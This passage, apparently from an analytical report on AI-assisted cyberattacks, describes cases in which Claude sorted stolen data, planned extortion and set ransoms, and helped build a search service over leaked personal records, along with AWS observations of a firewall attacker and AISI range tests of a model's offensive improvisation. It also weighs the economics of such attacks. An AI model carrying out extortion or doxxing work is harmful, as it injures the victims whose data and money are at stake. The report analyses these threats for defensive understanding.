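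Agents can do much of the preparation. Claude sorted stolen data for the 2025 extortionist, wrote several plans for profiting from each victim and set the ransoms. The hacktivist used Claude to build a search service that combined tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen records about people in the targeted political movement. According to Anthropic, one person made the whole platform.

Getting paid still depends on victims, buyers and banks cooperating, and the police try to stop them. An attacker who steals data from 300 companies may manage to negotiate with only a few at a time. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of attacks but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged. If more attackers sell the same kinds of data, the price may even fall. Spies are limited by how many analysts can read the results and how many officials can use them. GTG-1002 seems to have handed its access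 to other teams, which suggests that a good deal of human work followed the automated part. The need for people to pay for or use what is stolen looks like the most lasting limit after secrecy.

### Scale without depth

AWS argues that AI gave the firewall attacker efficiency and scale, not deeper technical skill. This is also plausible economically. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of breaking into Pellworth Medical, the fictional equipment firm, and collecting $100,000, so an attempt is worth $5,000 on average. If the attempt takes $20,000 of skilled labour, it loses money. If agents cut the cost to $1,000, Pellworth becomes a profitable target. A bank with a good security team might be worth far more, but if the chance of success there is one in 10,000, even a cheap attempt may not be profitable. On this view, cheap agents mostly increase harm to organisations with weak defences, and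 basic precautions keep working.

Most of the cases here fit the argument. Attackers used weak or default passwords to get into the firewalls and into one of BOSSAI's confirmed targets, a supplier of fire-dispatch technology. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the operation, so people were still mainly responsible for the depth of the intrusions.

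Many weakly defended organisations are important, however, including hospitals and emergency services. Attackers can also reach a strong organisation through a weak one. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The Russian espionage group reached officials and drone makers by compromising at least three companies that ran hotel Wi-Fi. Pellworth's own defences would be little help if the firm that hosts its email had weak security.

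The firewall attacker AWS observed in early 2026 failed when a network didn't match the plan, and had nobody who could improvise. In AISI's latest range tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did improvise on Zero Energy, and a person without that skill could in principle have started its runs. These results are the strongest evidence that the attacker's failures may have come from the limits of that period's models and the way the attacker used them.

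But nobody was watching that network, and criminals don't yet have the model without its safeguards, so AWS's description probably still fits most of the attackers organisations face today. Once open-weight models reach the same level, attackers with little skill could also get further into networks, especially where nobody responds to alerts.
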